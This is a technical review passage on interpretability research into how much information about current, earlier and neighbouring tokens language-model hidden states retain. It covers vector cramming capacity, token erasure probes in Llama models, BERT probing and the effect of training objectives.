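In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model can get out of one vector. They placed a separate trainable vector in front of each text and kept the model frozen. They then adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps, until the model predicted the text correctly token by token. They counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly, given the vector and the true preceding tokens.

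The experiments used passages from old books, recent fan fiction that the models could not have seen in training, and random sequences of words. Results for fan fiction were close to those for books, so memorization did not explain them. The experiments also measured how many bits the vector cut from the model's total log-loss on the text.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Bits saved per dimension, books |
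|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 72 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 1.19 |

Measured in bits, the results are not far above the linear estimate, although the token counts look much higher. Llama-3.1-8B's vector saved 4,866 bits on average, enough to specify about 325 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. The vector could hold more tokens than that because the model can already predict much of an ordinary text. Random words are partly predictable too, since a word's later tokens often follow from its first. The saving is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the counting bound, and close to what the best decoders achieved with sums of random codes.

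The number of tokens a vector can hold depends on more than its width. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have equally wide vectors, yet the Llama model reconstructed more than three times as many tokens from books. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) showed that depth also matters. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first layers, briefly retrained it, and repeated the test. One layer could reconstruct 97 tokens from a vector, two layers 184 and four layers 400, compared with 1,438 for the full model.

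That last figure, an average of 1,438 tokens, comes from a stricter test. Tarasov and colleagues found that a vector with over 99% accuracy often failed when the model had to generate the text from its own output, because the few errors tended to fall on the first two tokens and spoil everything after them. They therefore extended the text one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reconstruct it perfectly. The average shows that the original result was not an artefact of supplying the true preceding tokens.

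### Why a hidden state is different

An optimized input vector shows what a model can read, but the model has to produce its own hidden states in a single pass with fixed weights, without thousands of optimization steps for each text. *GradMem* (2026) gives an idea of how much those steps matter. It trained Llama-3.2-1B to store text in one vector using only one or two steps. At 95% accuracy, one step stored about 8 tokens and two steps about 32, while Kuratov and colleagues reached 512 with the same model at 99%.

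Another difference is that these experiments use an entire language model to unpack the vector over many layers, while a linear probe applies one matrix. The optimized vectors may not use a consistent code that such a matrix could learn. When Kuratov and colleagues optimized several vectors for the same text from different random starts, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on a straight line between two working vectors also produced errors.

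Finally, an optimized vector only has to store tokens. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors before questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, and left the original passage in place. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to about 41%, where guessing would score 25%. Training would eliminate hidden states that disrupted the model this badly, so models probably can't devote their hidden states to storage to the same extent.

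### What limited room can explain

If a linear probe misses a token two or three places back in a 4,096-dimensional vector, lack of room is unlikely to be the reason. Even on the pessimistic assumption that earlier tokens share only a tenth of the vector's squared length, about 20 of them could reach the threshold. BERT-base would have room for only about four under the same conditions, so crowding is a more plausible explanation there.

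The vector's capacity limits how far back a probe can read in a long text. No vector of this width can make every token of a 1,000-token document linearly readable with high accuracy, at least if its token codes behave like random ones. The model has to give some tokens a larger share of the vector's squared length than others, and a token with 0.1% of it will be nearly unreadable however well the experimenter trains the probe.

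For nearby tokens, a low score more likely reflects what the model did with them. The model may not have copied the token to that position, may have copied it too weakly, or may have later removed or re-encoded it. The capacity estimate is the same in every case, so it cannot be used to tell which one occurred.

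## Results in causal models, layer by layer

Feucht and colleagues measured earlier tokens in causal models most directly. At every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they used probes to recover a position's own token and up to three tokens before it. In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy on all of these tokens falls gradually with depth. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, it falls much more steeply, within roughly the first ten of the 32 layers.

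### What the experiment measured

Feucht and colleagues expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that causal models gather facts about a subject, such as a film or a building, at the last token of its name. They thought the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might contain an encoding of "Star", and they trained probes to look for it.

Feucht and colleagues trained each probe on text from 1,000 documents in the Pile, using positions both inside and outside names. They then tested the probes on several datasets. One was CounterFact, a collection of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", from which they kept only the prompts that the model completes correctly. To find multi-token words, they split 500 Wikipedia articles (about 256,000 tokens) at spaces. To find names, they ran spaCy, a language-processing library, on the same articles and ignored dates,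 amounts and other numbers.

The paper plots the read-out accuracies as curves and gives almost no numerical values for them, so the table below describes the shape of each curve.

| Positions tested | Cases, Llama-2-7b | Cases, Llama-3-8b | Own and preceding tokens as depth increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions in unseen Pile text | 273,000 | not reported | Gradual fall |
| Last token of CounterFact subjects | 5,063 | 5,495 | Steep early fall |
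| Last token of multi-token words | 80,606 | 91,935 | Steep early fall |
| Last token of named entities | 36,723 | 36,723 | Steep early fall |
| First and middle tokens of CounterFact subjects | not stated | not reported | Little or no fall |
| One-token CounterFact subjects | not stated | not reported | Preceding token readable in nearly 100% of cases |

The code that Feucht (2024) published also leaves out the result files, but the trained probes are public, so anyone can compute the missing accuracies by running the two models and their probes on test text.

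### Ordinary text

On unseen Pile text, accuracy for the token at the position being read and for the preceding token declines through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while accuracy for the next token rises. One would expect this from a model trained only to predict the next token. The decline doesn't show that the model removes the earlier tokens, because their share of the vector can also shrink as later layers add to it.

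The smooth curve is also an average over very different positions. According to the published counts, last tokens of multi-token words make up about 31% of the Wikipedia test text. If accuracy dropped by 60 points at those positions and stayed constant at all others, the average would drop by about 19 points. Accuracy could therefore decline gently across ordinary text while declining steeply at the ends of multi-token words.

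Rizwan and colleagues found the same decline for a position's own token, using a much smaller probe. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, on Wikipedia text. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest in roughly the middle half of the network, and then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Feucht and colleagues describe no such recovery, but the two experiments used different models and different probes, and it is unclear which difference is responsible.

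If a position's own token becomes readable again in later layers, the middle layers probably still contained it, despite their low scores, in a form that the probe couldn't use. Earlier positions in a causal model have no access to that token, so a later layer can't copy it back from them.

### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues found token erasure at the last tokens of CounterFact subjects. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, probes for "Star" and for "Wars" itself both lose accuracy sharply in the early layers. Other tokens in the same prompts don't show this pattern. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues put the change at around layer 10, about a third of the way through the model.

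The same fall appears at the last token of names in Wikipedia articles and of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "intermittent", which Llama-2-7b receives as "inter", "mitt" and "ent". These tests matter because CounterFact prompts are short and use a limited set of templates, whereas Wikipedia articles are running text. Llama-3-8b shows a similar pattern in all three tests.

The published code counts a token as the last in a word only if the next token lies outside every word on the list. When two multi-token words are adjacent, the code therefore groups the last token of the first word with the comparison tokens. This should make the difference between words and other tokens look slightly smaller than it is.

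#### First and middle tokens

If erasure came from a name's tokens being unusual, it should appear throughout the name. To check this, Feucht and colleagues separated first, middle and last subject tokens in Llama-2-7b. Their two descriptions of the result both support a difference between last tokens and the rest, but don't quite agree on its extent. According to the figure caption, only last tokens show an erasing effect. According to the accompanying text, the drop still exists for first and middle tokens but is "not as drastic".

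Feucht and colleagues report more clearly that the token just before a name remains readable at the name's first token. In "the movie Star Wars", this would mean that "movie" can still be read at "Star" after "Star" has become unreadable at "Wars". Distance can't explain the difference, because both are cases of offset −1, but only "Star" and "Wars" belong to the same name.

#### One-token subjects

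The results for subjects of different lengths support the same conclusion. When a subject has two or three tokens, the second-to-last token becomes hard to read from the last one. When a subject has only one token, the probe identifies the token before it in nearly 100% of cases, even excluding those where that token is the start marker. This accuracy is higher than at tokens outside subjects.

When a subject is a single token, the token before it belongs to the surrounding sentence. If models merge the pieces of a name into one representation, a one-token name has no pieces to merge, so there is no reason for the preceding token to disappear.

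Some of this high accuracy probably comes from the templates, though. The word before a one-token subject in a short factual prompt is often "of" or "in", which a probe can guess from very little information. The token before "Wars" is much harder to guess. A fairer comparison would use only the vector at "Wars" and measure the loss for "Star" at offset −1 and for "movie" at offset −2, each relative to how well it can be predicted from the token "Wars" alone. If the loss were smaller for "movie" despite its greater distance, the effect would have to depend on the boundaries of the name.

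### A score for erasure

Feucht and colleagues used the pattern to score how much any sequence of tokens looks like a single unit. The score is high when the model makes tokens inside the sequence, but not those before it, less readable.

It starts from the drop in the probability that the probes give to the right token between the second layer and the tenth. For probed position *t* and offset *i*, the drop is

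$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(2)}(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(2)}) - P_i^{(10)}(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(10)}).$$

The superscripts count layers from one. The paper counts from zero and calls the same layers 1 and 9. For a sequence of *n* tokens from position *p* to position *q*, the score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

The sign *s*(*t*, *i*) is +1 if the token to be named lies inside the sequence and −1 if the token lies before the sequence. The first term adds the last token's loss of its own identity. The score excludes offset −3, although the published code contains a disabled line that would include it.

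Take "Hawaii", which Llama-2-7b splits into "Hawai" and "i", in the phrase "went to Hawaii". The probabilities below are invented.

| Probed position | Token to name | Offset | After layer 2 | After layer 10 | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | i | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + |
| i | Hawai | −1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | + |
| i | to | −2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | − |
| Hawai | to | −1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | − |
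| Hawai | went | −2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | − |

The drops inside the word total 1.35, and those outside it total 0.20. The difference is 1.15, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.23.

The minus signs help to place the boundaries. "Calgary" is made up of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary", and "g" loses information about "Cal". This loss lowers the score of the sequence "g", "ary" because "Cal" lies outside it, so the full word tends to score higher than its ending.

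### Scores that erasure alone can't explain

A two-token sequence has two terms with a plus sign and three with a minus sign. No drop can be larger than 1. If both inside tokens went from certain to unreadable and the outside tokens didn't change, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Positive drops outside the sequence lower the score, so it can exceed 0.4 only if at least one token before the sequence became more readable between the second layer and the tenth.

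Longer sequences have higher ceilings because more of their terms lie inside. For *n* tokens, with *n* at least two, there are always three outside terms and 2*n* − 2 others, so the ceiling without any outside gain is

$$\frac{2n-2}{2n+1}.$$

Feucht and colleagues list the ten sequences that scored highest for Llama-2-7b on Pile text. All of them exceed this ceiling except a row of 72 equals signs.

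| Sequence | Tokens, as listed | Ceiling without outside gains | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 2 | 0.40 | 0.716 |
| lower case | 3 | 0.57 | 0.736 |
| excursion | 4 | 0.67 | 0.713 |
| 72 equals signs | 8 | 0.82 | 0.713 |

The five signed terms must add up to about 3.58 for "storm" to reach 0.716. Completely erasing both of its tokens would contribute only 2, so the remaining 1.58 must come from the three outside terms. The probability of naming a token before "storm" must therefore have risen by more than 0.5 on average.

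The token counts in these lists may be too high. "HP" and "MG" are listed as three tokens each but have only two letters, so the counts may include an extra token such as the start marker. With fewer tokens, the ceilings would be lower and the excess larger. The beginning of a document is also an exception, because the code omits terms for which no earlier token exists. A two-token sequence right after the start marker could therefore reach 0.5 through erasure alone.

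Outside tokens can become more readable because later attention layers copy more information about them, or because the MLPs make that information easier to extract. Selection probably exaggerates the effect in the published lists. The code cuts texts off at 256 tokens for this purpose, and a document of that length contains 32,896 possible sequences, so 500 such documents contain about 16 million. The lists show the highest averages among sequences that were selected in a document, and most of those averages come from only two or three occurrences. Sequences that have a large gain just outside them by chance will therefore be overrepresented at the top.

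A high score is therefore evidence of a contrast across a boundary, and only partly evidence of erasure inside it. Setting negative drops (gains) outside the boundary to zero would stop them from raising the score while keeping the penalty that places the boundaries.

### The vocabulary that the score recovers

Feucht and colleagues used the score to look for a model's "implicit vocabulary", the words, names and phrases that it may treat as units even though the tokenizer splits them. Their algorithm scores every sequence in a document and accepts the highest-scoring one. It then repeatedly accepts the next highest that doesn't overlap with those already chosen, until the segments cover the whole document, with single tokens filling any gaps. The final list contains every multi-token segment that occurs more than once, with its average score.

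In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring segments were "dramatic" at 0.58, "twists" at 0.56 and "low bass" at 0.42. Some multi-token words in the passage did not score highly.

On larger collections of 500 documents each, Feucht and colleagues compared the recovered sequences with all the multi-token words and named entities in the text:

| Model | Text | Sequences recovered | That are words | That are named entities | Share of all words found | Share of all entities found |
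|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 30.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7b | Pile | 1,658 | 29.6% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3-8b | Wikipedia | 892 | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8b | Pile | 819 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Adding the figures for words and entities gives 44.9% for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, the paper's headline figure, and about 5% for Llama-3-8b. The paper gives 29.68% for Llama-2-7b on the Pile, which seems to be the figure for words alone, since adding entities would give about 38%.

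The method finds fewer than one in 50 of the multi-token words and entities in either collection, partly because its rules exclude any word that appears only once or that scores lower than a longer or shifted sequence. But the top results include "North Dakota" and "Kuwait", so the selection isn't random.

The low precision for Llama-3-8b is harder to judge. Its vocabulary is four times as large, so more common words are single tokens and can't appear in the list. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its implicit vocabulary consists of longer expressions instead. Some of the results fit this, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Others are hard to see as units of meaning, including "are brownish", "order of the NK" and fragments of web page code. Many of these come from text that repeats a fixed pattern, so the score may partly reflect repetition.

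In Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, the method finds 1.6% of words when the comparison ends at the tenth layer, but only 0.2% when it ends at the sixth and 0.3% when it ends at the 14th, 18th or 22nd. The share of recovered sequences that are words stays between 31% and 33% for all these end points. If tokens disappeared by the tenth layer and stayed unreadable, the later end points should work about as well as the tenth. The paper doesn't explain why they find fewer words.

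This means that erasure is a poor detector of words. Even if probes lose accuracy at most word endings, many other sequences in the text can show a similar drop, and an algorithm that works backwards from the drop will then mostly find those other sequences. This does not undermine the accuracy curves at the ends of words, which Feucht and colleagues measured without using the score.

### Possible artefacts

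#### Rare tokens

Pieces of names are rarer than words like "is" and "of", and a probe trained on only a few examples of a token may fail to recognize it. Feucht and colleagues reject this explanation for Llama-2-7b, partly based on counts of how often the test sequences occurred in the training text. They also point out that the first and middle tokens of names are rare too but show no comparable drop.

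The probes for all layers were also trained on the same text, so the rarity of name endings should lower accuracy at both the second and tenth layers, and can't by itself produce a fall between them. It could still make a fall steeper. If the signal for every token weakens with depth, the probes will fail first on tokens with few training examples, and name endings will seem to lose more information than they do. The comparison with first and middle tokens counts against this, but less strongly if those tokens also show a milder drop, as the paper's appendix says. A test comparing name endings with equally frequent tokens elsewhere would settle whether rarity makes the fall steeper.

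#### Short prompts

The short length of CounterFact prompts probably doesn't explain the steep fall. The probes were trained on long documents, while most CounterFact prompts are a single sentence. Hidden states near the start of a text may differ from later ones, so a probe could do badly on short prompts for reasons unrelated to names. But such an effect would apply to all tokens in a prompt, and the steep fall occurs mainly at the last token of the subject. The Wikipedia results make this explanation even less likely.

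It is unclear which prompts produced the CounterFact curves. The captions give 5,063 cases for Llama-2-7b, the number of original CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. But Feucht writes in the notes on the code that all CounterFact tests used a larger set, with added questions about the creators of albums, films and series. The paper reports 12,135 correctly completed prompts for that set. The published test script never runs the step that removes wrongly answered prompts, because that step depends on a misspelled file name, so anyone repeating the experiment has to filter the prompts separately.

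#### Very large probes

The probes have many weights and were trained on little text, so they are probably much worse than the best linear read-out. Two of the existing measurements could show how large the gap is.

At the embedding layer, every vocabulary entry has its own vector, so a perfect linear probe would identify a position's own token every time. Any errors must come from the probe's training. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes to predict the next token from the normalized final hidden state. The model's output matrix takes the same vector as input and has the same shape as the probe, so a well-trained probe should predict the next token about as accurately as the model does. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would give a direct estimate of the accuracy lost to limited training.

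Rizwan and colleagues' result is somewhat reassuring about the position's own token, because their probe has far fewer weights and still loses accuracy towards the middle of the network. But they averaged over all tokens and didn't separate the ends of words, so they didn't test for erasure.

#### Missing baselines

Feucht and colleagues don't subtract what can be predicted about the previous token from the current token alone. The published code contains a function that builds a lookup table for this purpose, but the test script never uses it.

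This gap matters for erasure because the current token also becomes harder to read at the same positions. Once "Wars" is unreadable, a probe can no longer use it to guess "Star", so some of the loss at offset −1 could be a side effect of the loss at offset 0. Conditional probing would separate the two losses.

#### One family of models

Both models are from Meta's Llama family and similar in size, and all the test sets are in English. The published training script also accepts Pythia-6.9b, a model from the research group EleutherAI, but the paper includes no results for it.

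The entities in the tests are also well known. Feucht and colleagues note that they did not test fictional towns or people who aren't famous. If erasure happens because a model recognizes a name, invented names should show less of it. If the drop were equally steep for invented names, the cause would more likely be something general about the ends of names.

### Replications and related results

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of token erasure in a model outside this pair, or a probe for identifying tokens more than three places back in ordinary text in a large causal model. A 2019 comparison of training objectives by Voita and colleagues also included a causal transformer, but it belongs with the results on bidirectional models.

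*From Tokens to Words* (2024) supports this timing. It examined when a causal model's hidden state at the last token of a word can be decoded as the whole word. Most words took three to five layers, and some took up to 15. These layers overlap with those where the separate tokens become unreadable, as one would expect if the model were replacing the tokens with a representation of the word. However, 23% of multi-token words never became decodable as whole words. Checking whether these words also show less erasure would help test the connection.

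*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) comes close to such a test. It ranked split words by how successfully the model combines their pieces, then compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. A linear probe on an early-layer hidden state at the last token could separate the two groups, both for isolated words and for words in context. The probe's accuracy fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. The early layers therefore contain a readable sign of whether the pieces have combined, but the probe doesn't measure whether the original tokens are still readable. Leaving out the middle 60% of words also makes the groups easier to separate.

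The closest evidence for longer distances comes from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a large language model's last-layer hidden state at the final period. All three probes reached high accuracy. The subject is three tokens before the period even in the shortest such sentence, "Dogs chase cats.", and four tokens before it in "The dog chased the cat."

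This result seems to conflict with the decline that Feucht and colleagues found in the last layers, but the tasks are very different. The subject, verb and object probes choose only among the words of a controlled set of sentences, and they target a grammatical role instead of a fixed distance. A period may also be a favourable position to probe, because it follows the whole sentence. The result shows that words from several positions back can leave linearly readable traces in the last layer, but not how many arbitrary tokens one could name there.

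*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes at every layer of three models to predict upcoming tokens, up to eight ahead, in continuations of Pile text. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was no longer clearly better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The same design would work for earlier tokens. One would extend the offsets beyond −3 until the hidden state no longer added anything to the own-token baseline, and report that distance separately for the ends of words and for other positions.

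## Results in bidirectional models and the effect of the training objective

Neighbouring tokens are much harder to recover from BERT's vectors than a position's own token. Experiments that trained one architecture in three ways suggest that this is because the top layers mainly represent what the training objective requires at the output. This is the next token in a causal model and the position's own token in a masked one.

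### Own tokens in BERT

Brunner and colleagues ran their main tests on pairs of sentences from a collection of paraphrases. A network with 1,000 hidden units identified the input token at a vector's own position about as well as the linear map, which reached 93% at the last layer. Both worked better when trained to match the input vector's direction than when trained to minimize the distance to it, so BERT probably encodes a token's identity mostly in the vector's direction.

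Paraphrases may make this task easier because the two sentences share many words, so attention can copy a word from where it appears in the other sentence. In one example, the vector at "long" in "long-term growth strategy" drew on the same phrase in the second sentence. The results were similar on single sentences with an average of 11 tokens, which rarely repeat words. But those sentences also offer fewer candidates, so the comparison doesn't rule out that copying helped with the paraphrases.

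Brunner and colleagues also tested each map on layers other than the one it was trained on. The map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 identified 94% at that layer, and its accuracy rose at almost every step back towards the input. A likely reason is that a map trained on layer 12 can use only information about the token that survived every layer, and this information is also present in earlier layers. A map trained on layer 1 can rely on details that later layers overwrite. If a probe trained on an early layer fails at a later one, information about the token may therefore still be present in a different form.

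In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) read hidden states without a trained map. They took a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and looked up the vocabulary entry whose embedding was closest in direction to each hidden state. At the position of "ashamed", the closest entry was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9. It fell to second at layer 10 and out of the top five at layers 11 and 12. By the last layer, "scenery" was the closest entry at dozens of unrelated positions in the same review. One review isn't enough to estimate a rate, and fine-tuning may have changed the last layers, but the example is consistent with the decline that Brunner and colleagues found for untrained look-ups.

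### Neighbouring tokens in BERT

Brunner and colleagues trained the same kinds of map to recover the tokens one, two and three places to either side of a position. Accuracy fell with distance and depth, and was always far below the accuracy for the token at that position. They plot these results as curves without giving the values.

Two missing baselines make the curves hard to interpret. The first is how well the input token at a position predicts each neighbour by itself. Accuracy differed between left and right neighbours, which Brunner and colleagues take as a sign that BERT treats the two sides differently. But English alone could produce this difference, because a token may predict what follows it better than what precedes it.

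There is also no baseline for position, and a map may identify a neighbouring token partly from its position embedding. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. Neighbour accuracy may therefore fall with depth partly because position information is lost, even if information about the neighbouring tokens survives.

A vector can also contain facts about a neighbour without identifying it. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained small non-linear classifiers to answer a two-way question about one word, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from another word's final-layer vector. They balanced the sentences so that the probed word alone gave no clue, and confirmed that classifiers given word vectors without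 context scored at chance.

The classifiers could usually predict from BERT's vectors at the other words whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate. They predicted its gender with only about 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. With the first GPT model, they predicted all three properties almost perfectly from the vector at any word after the subject. Follow-up tests suggested that the models encode such general properties more robustly than a word's identity. A causal model's last layer can therefore keep useful information about an earlier word even where a probe can no longer identify that word.

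### How a small share can still identify a token

Brunner and colleagues' other measurement concerns influence. They calculated how much a hidden state changes when one of the input vectors changes slightly. For the hidden state at position *j* after layer *ℓ*, the share of input token *i* is

$$c_{i,j}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\big\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial h_i^{(0)} \big\rVert}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial h_j^{(\ell)} / \partial h_k^{(0)} \big\rVert},$$

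where the numerator is the size of the derivative and the denominator makes the shares add up to one.

| After layer | Own token's median share | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | about 30% |

The nearest neighbours have the most influence at every depth, but they contribute mainly in the early layers, while tokens more than ten places away contribute mainly in the later ones. From about layer 4, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs account for a larger share of their own vectors than prepositions and determiners.

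The exact shares depend on the method. An earlier version of the paper weighted each influence by its effect on the output of a fine-tuned BERT. With that weighting, the median share of a position's own token was 42.6% after layer 1 and 7.5% after layer 11.

With a share of only 10.7%, 93% of tokens can still be identifiable because the remaining 89.3% is divided among many other tokens. As a rough illustration, suppose the shares were the lengths of perpendicular contributions to the vector. In a text of 58 tokens, each of the other 57 would have about 1.6%. Squared lengths add up for perpendicular vectors, so the own token would account for about 45% of the vector's squared length. If only ten other tokens contributed, with 8.9% each, the own token would still account for about 13%. In the idealized model of random codes, about 1.1% of the squared length is enough to pick out one of 58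 candidates in 768 dimensions.

A position's own token is also represented more directly, because its input vector is in the residual stream from the start, while every other token's passes through an attention head's matrix. A linear map can learn to read the direct form and ignore the others, even when another token has more influence.

### One architecture with three objectives

BERT and Llama differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show what causes their different patterns. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, kept most of these factors constant. They trained the same six-layer transformer architecture, with 512-dimensional vectors, separately to predict the next token, to restore masked tokens, and to translate. The translation model also had a decoder, a second network that generates the translation,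 but they analyzed only the part that processes the source sentence.

All three models used the same source sentences and the same initial weights. The main experiments used 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, and the two language models trained on only the English side. The findings also held for other dataset sizes, for English-French data and for different initial weights.

Voita and colleagues compared hidden states directly instead of training a probe. They chose 100 words at random from the 5,000 most common vocabulary entries and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. For each occurrence, they found the most similar hidden states at the same layer and counted how many had the same token immediately to the left, or to the right. If the hidden states closest to one occurrence of "bank" all come from the phrase "river bank", the preceding token has a strong effect on the hidden state.

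For a position's own token, they mixed the 1,000 occurrences of each word with 9,000 occurrences of similar words. For example, the vectors for "is" had to stay separate from those for "are", "was" and "were".

In the causal model, the preceding token had less effect with depth, while the next token had more. In the masked model, the effect of both neighbours grew until layer 2 and then declined. Own tokens followed a different course under each objective:

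| Objective | Tokens a position can attend to | What the final vector is for | Own token with increasing depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Itself and earlier tokens | Naming the next token | Fades steadily |
| Masked token | Whole sentence | Naming the original token at this position | Fades, then recovers in the top layers |
| Translation | Whole sentence | Giving the decoder information about the source | Fades only slightly |

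A second method gave a similar result. Voita and colleagues sorted 5 million hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a state's cluster carries about its token. In the masked model, this information fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two.

Both methods measure how prominent a token is in the vector, not whether a probe can read it. A token that accounts for a few per cent of a vector's squared length hardly affects which other vectors are closest, but a linear probe may still identify it. The preceding token's decline in the causal model therefore doesn't show that it has become unreadable, although Feucht and colleagues later used probes and found a similar decline in Llama-2-7b.

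The same distinction matters for the recovery in the masked model. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model regains the lost information from other tokens in the context. But in BERT, Brunner and colleagues could use a linear map at every layer to identify most input tokens from the vectors at their own positions. The token's identity may therefore remain in the vector throughout, and the top layers may only make it prominent again. Settling this would require training a probe at each layer of Voita and colleagues' masked model.

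### What the output requires

Voita and colleagues explain these patterns by the two uses of a hidden state. It helps produce the output at its own position, and it supplies information to other positions in later layers. After the last layer, no position attends to it, so only the first use remains.

A causal model uses the current and preceding tokens to predict the next one, but once it has extracted what they imply, it has little need to keep them prominent. Grammatical information follows the same pattern. Voita and colleagues used tags that describe what a word combines with on its left and on its right. The causal model first built up the left-hand part of the tag, then lost it as the right-hand part emerged.

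The training objective may not fully explain this, however. Using probes, Rizwan and colleagues found that information about a position's own token partly returned in the later layers of causal Llama and Gemma models, although next-token prediction gives no obvious reason to restore it.

It is less obvious why a masked model should restore a token that it can already see. The reason lies in how training corrupts the input. Of the positions at which the model has to predict a token, 10% keep the original and 10% contain a random token. When the model sees an ordinary token at such a position, it is therefore genuine about half the time. Let *p* be the probability of that token given the surrounding text, and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. If every vocabulary entry is equally likely as a random replacement, the probability that the visible token is the right answer is

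$$\frac{p}{p + 1/|V|}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token that has a 1% chance in its context is the right answer 99.7% of the time, while one with a one-in-a-million chance is right only 3% of the time. The best strategy is therefore to check the token against its context and then output it unless it is very implausible. This order is consistent with the masked model, where neighbours have their strongest effect at layer 2 and the position's own token returns at the top.

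Voita and colleagues' results support this explanation. At positions where a random token replaced the original, information about the random token fell with depth, while information about the original rose. The top layers evidently represent the token that the model predicts, which at most positions is also the input token. Correctly reading a position's own token near the top of a masked model is therefore weaker evidence of memory than reading it in a middle layer.

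The translation model makes no predictions at the source sentence's positions. Its decoder can attend to all the final vectors and needs information about which words the sentence contains and in what order. Each position's own token therefore stays prominent in its vector, and the vectors retain more information about position than those in the other two models.

### Separating the mask from the objective

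The masked and translation models can both attend to the whole sentence, so the attention mask can't explain why only the masked model recovers each position's own token. The cause must be the training objective, including the corrupted input that comes with it.

Corrupting the input during training also affects how much rare tokens influence other positions. Rare tokens strongly influenced the vectors at other positions in the causal model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues then retrained the causal and translation models, replacing each input token with a random one 10% of the time, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. A model often given wrong tokens apparently learns not to rely on a surprising token before taking its context into account.

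The effect of the causal mask is clearest for tokens to the right of a position. In Klafka and Ettinger's experiment, probes of GPT's vectors scored at chance on every word that came later in the sentence, while BERT's vectors contained information about words on both sides.

The attention mask's effect on information about a position's own token and the tokens before it is less clear. This information fades more in the causal model than in the translation model, but those models differ in both mask and objective. Voita and colleagues also found that the vectors of the masked language model and the translation model resembled each other more than either resembled the causal model's. They offer both the mask and the objective as explanations, since these two models both have access to the whole sentence and focus on the current token.

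### Newer encoders and diffusion models

Voita and colleagues' models are very small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the neighbour tests on a recent large bidirectional model. The closest evidence comes from diffusion language models, which attend in both directions and fill in masked positions over several passes.

In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to LLaDA-8B, a 32-layer diffusion model. Using only ten maths problems, they compared the lens's top prediction at each layer with the token in the finished text. At both masked and already visible positions, accuracy was low in the early layers and rose with depth, most clearly near the last layer. Accuracy was higher for visible tokens.

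The late rise at visible positions resembles the recovery that Voita and colleagues found. But the lens can't show whether information about each position's own token declines before this rise, because in the early layers it misses tokens that a trained probe could read.

LLaDA's training also scores predictions only at masked positions, so unlike BERT's, it does not directly reward the model for reproducing a visible token. The rise at visible positions may be a side effect of layers learning to write predictions at masked ones.

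Masked positions show more clearly what attention brings in, because the vector there starts with no information about the missing token. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a small test on LLaDA in which linear probes were used to predict the broad lexical class of the hidden token with 10%, 50% or 90% of tokens masked. The probes did much better when few tokens were masked. The visible context evidently supplies a good deal of information about the missing token, but the test doesn't show whether the neighbouring tokens can also be identified from the vector.

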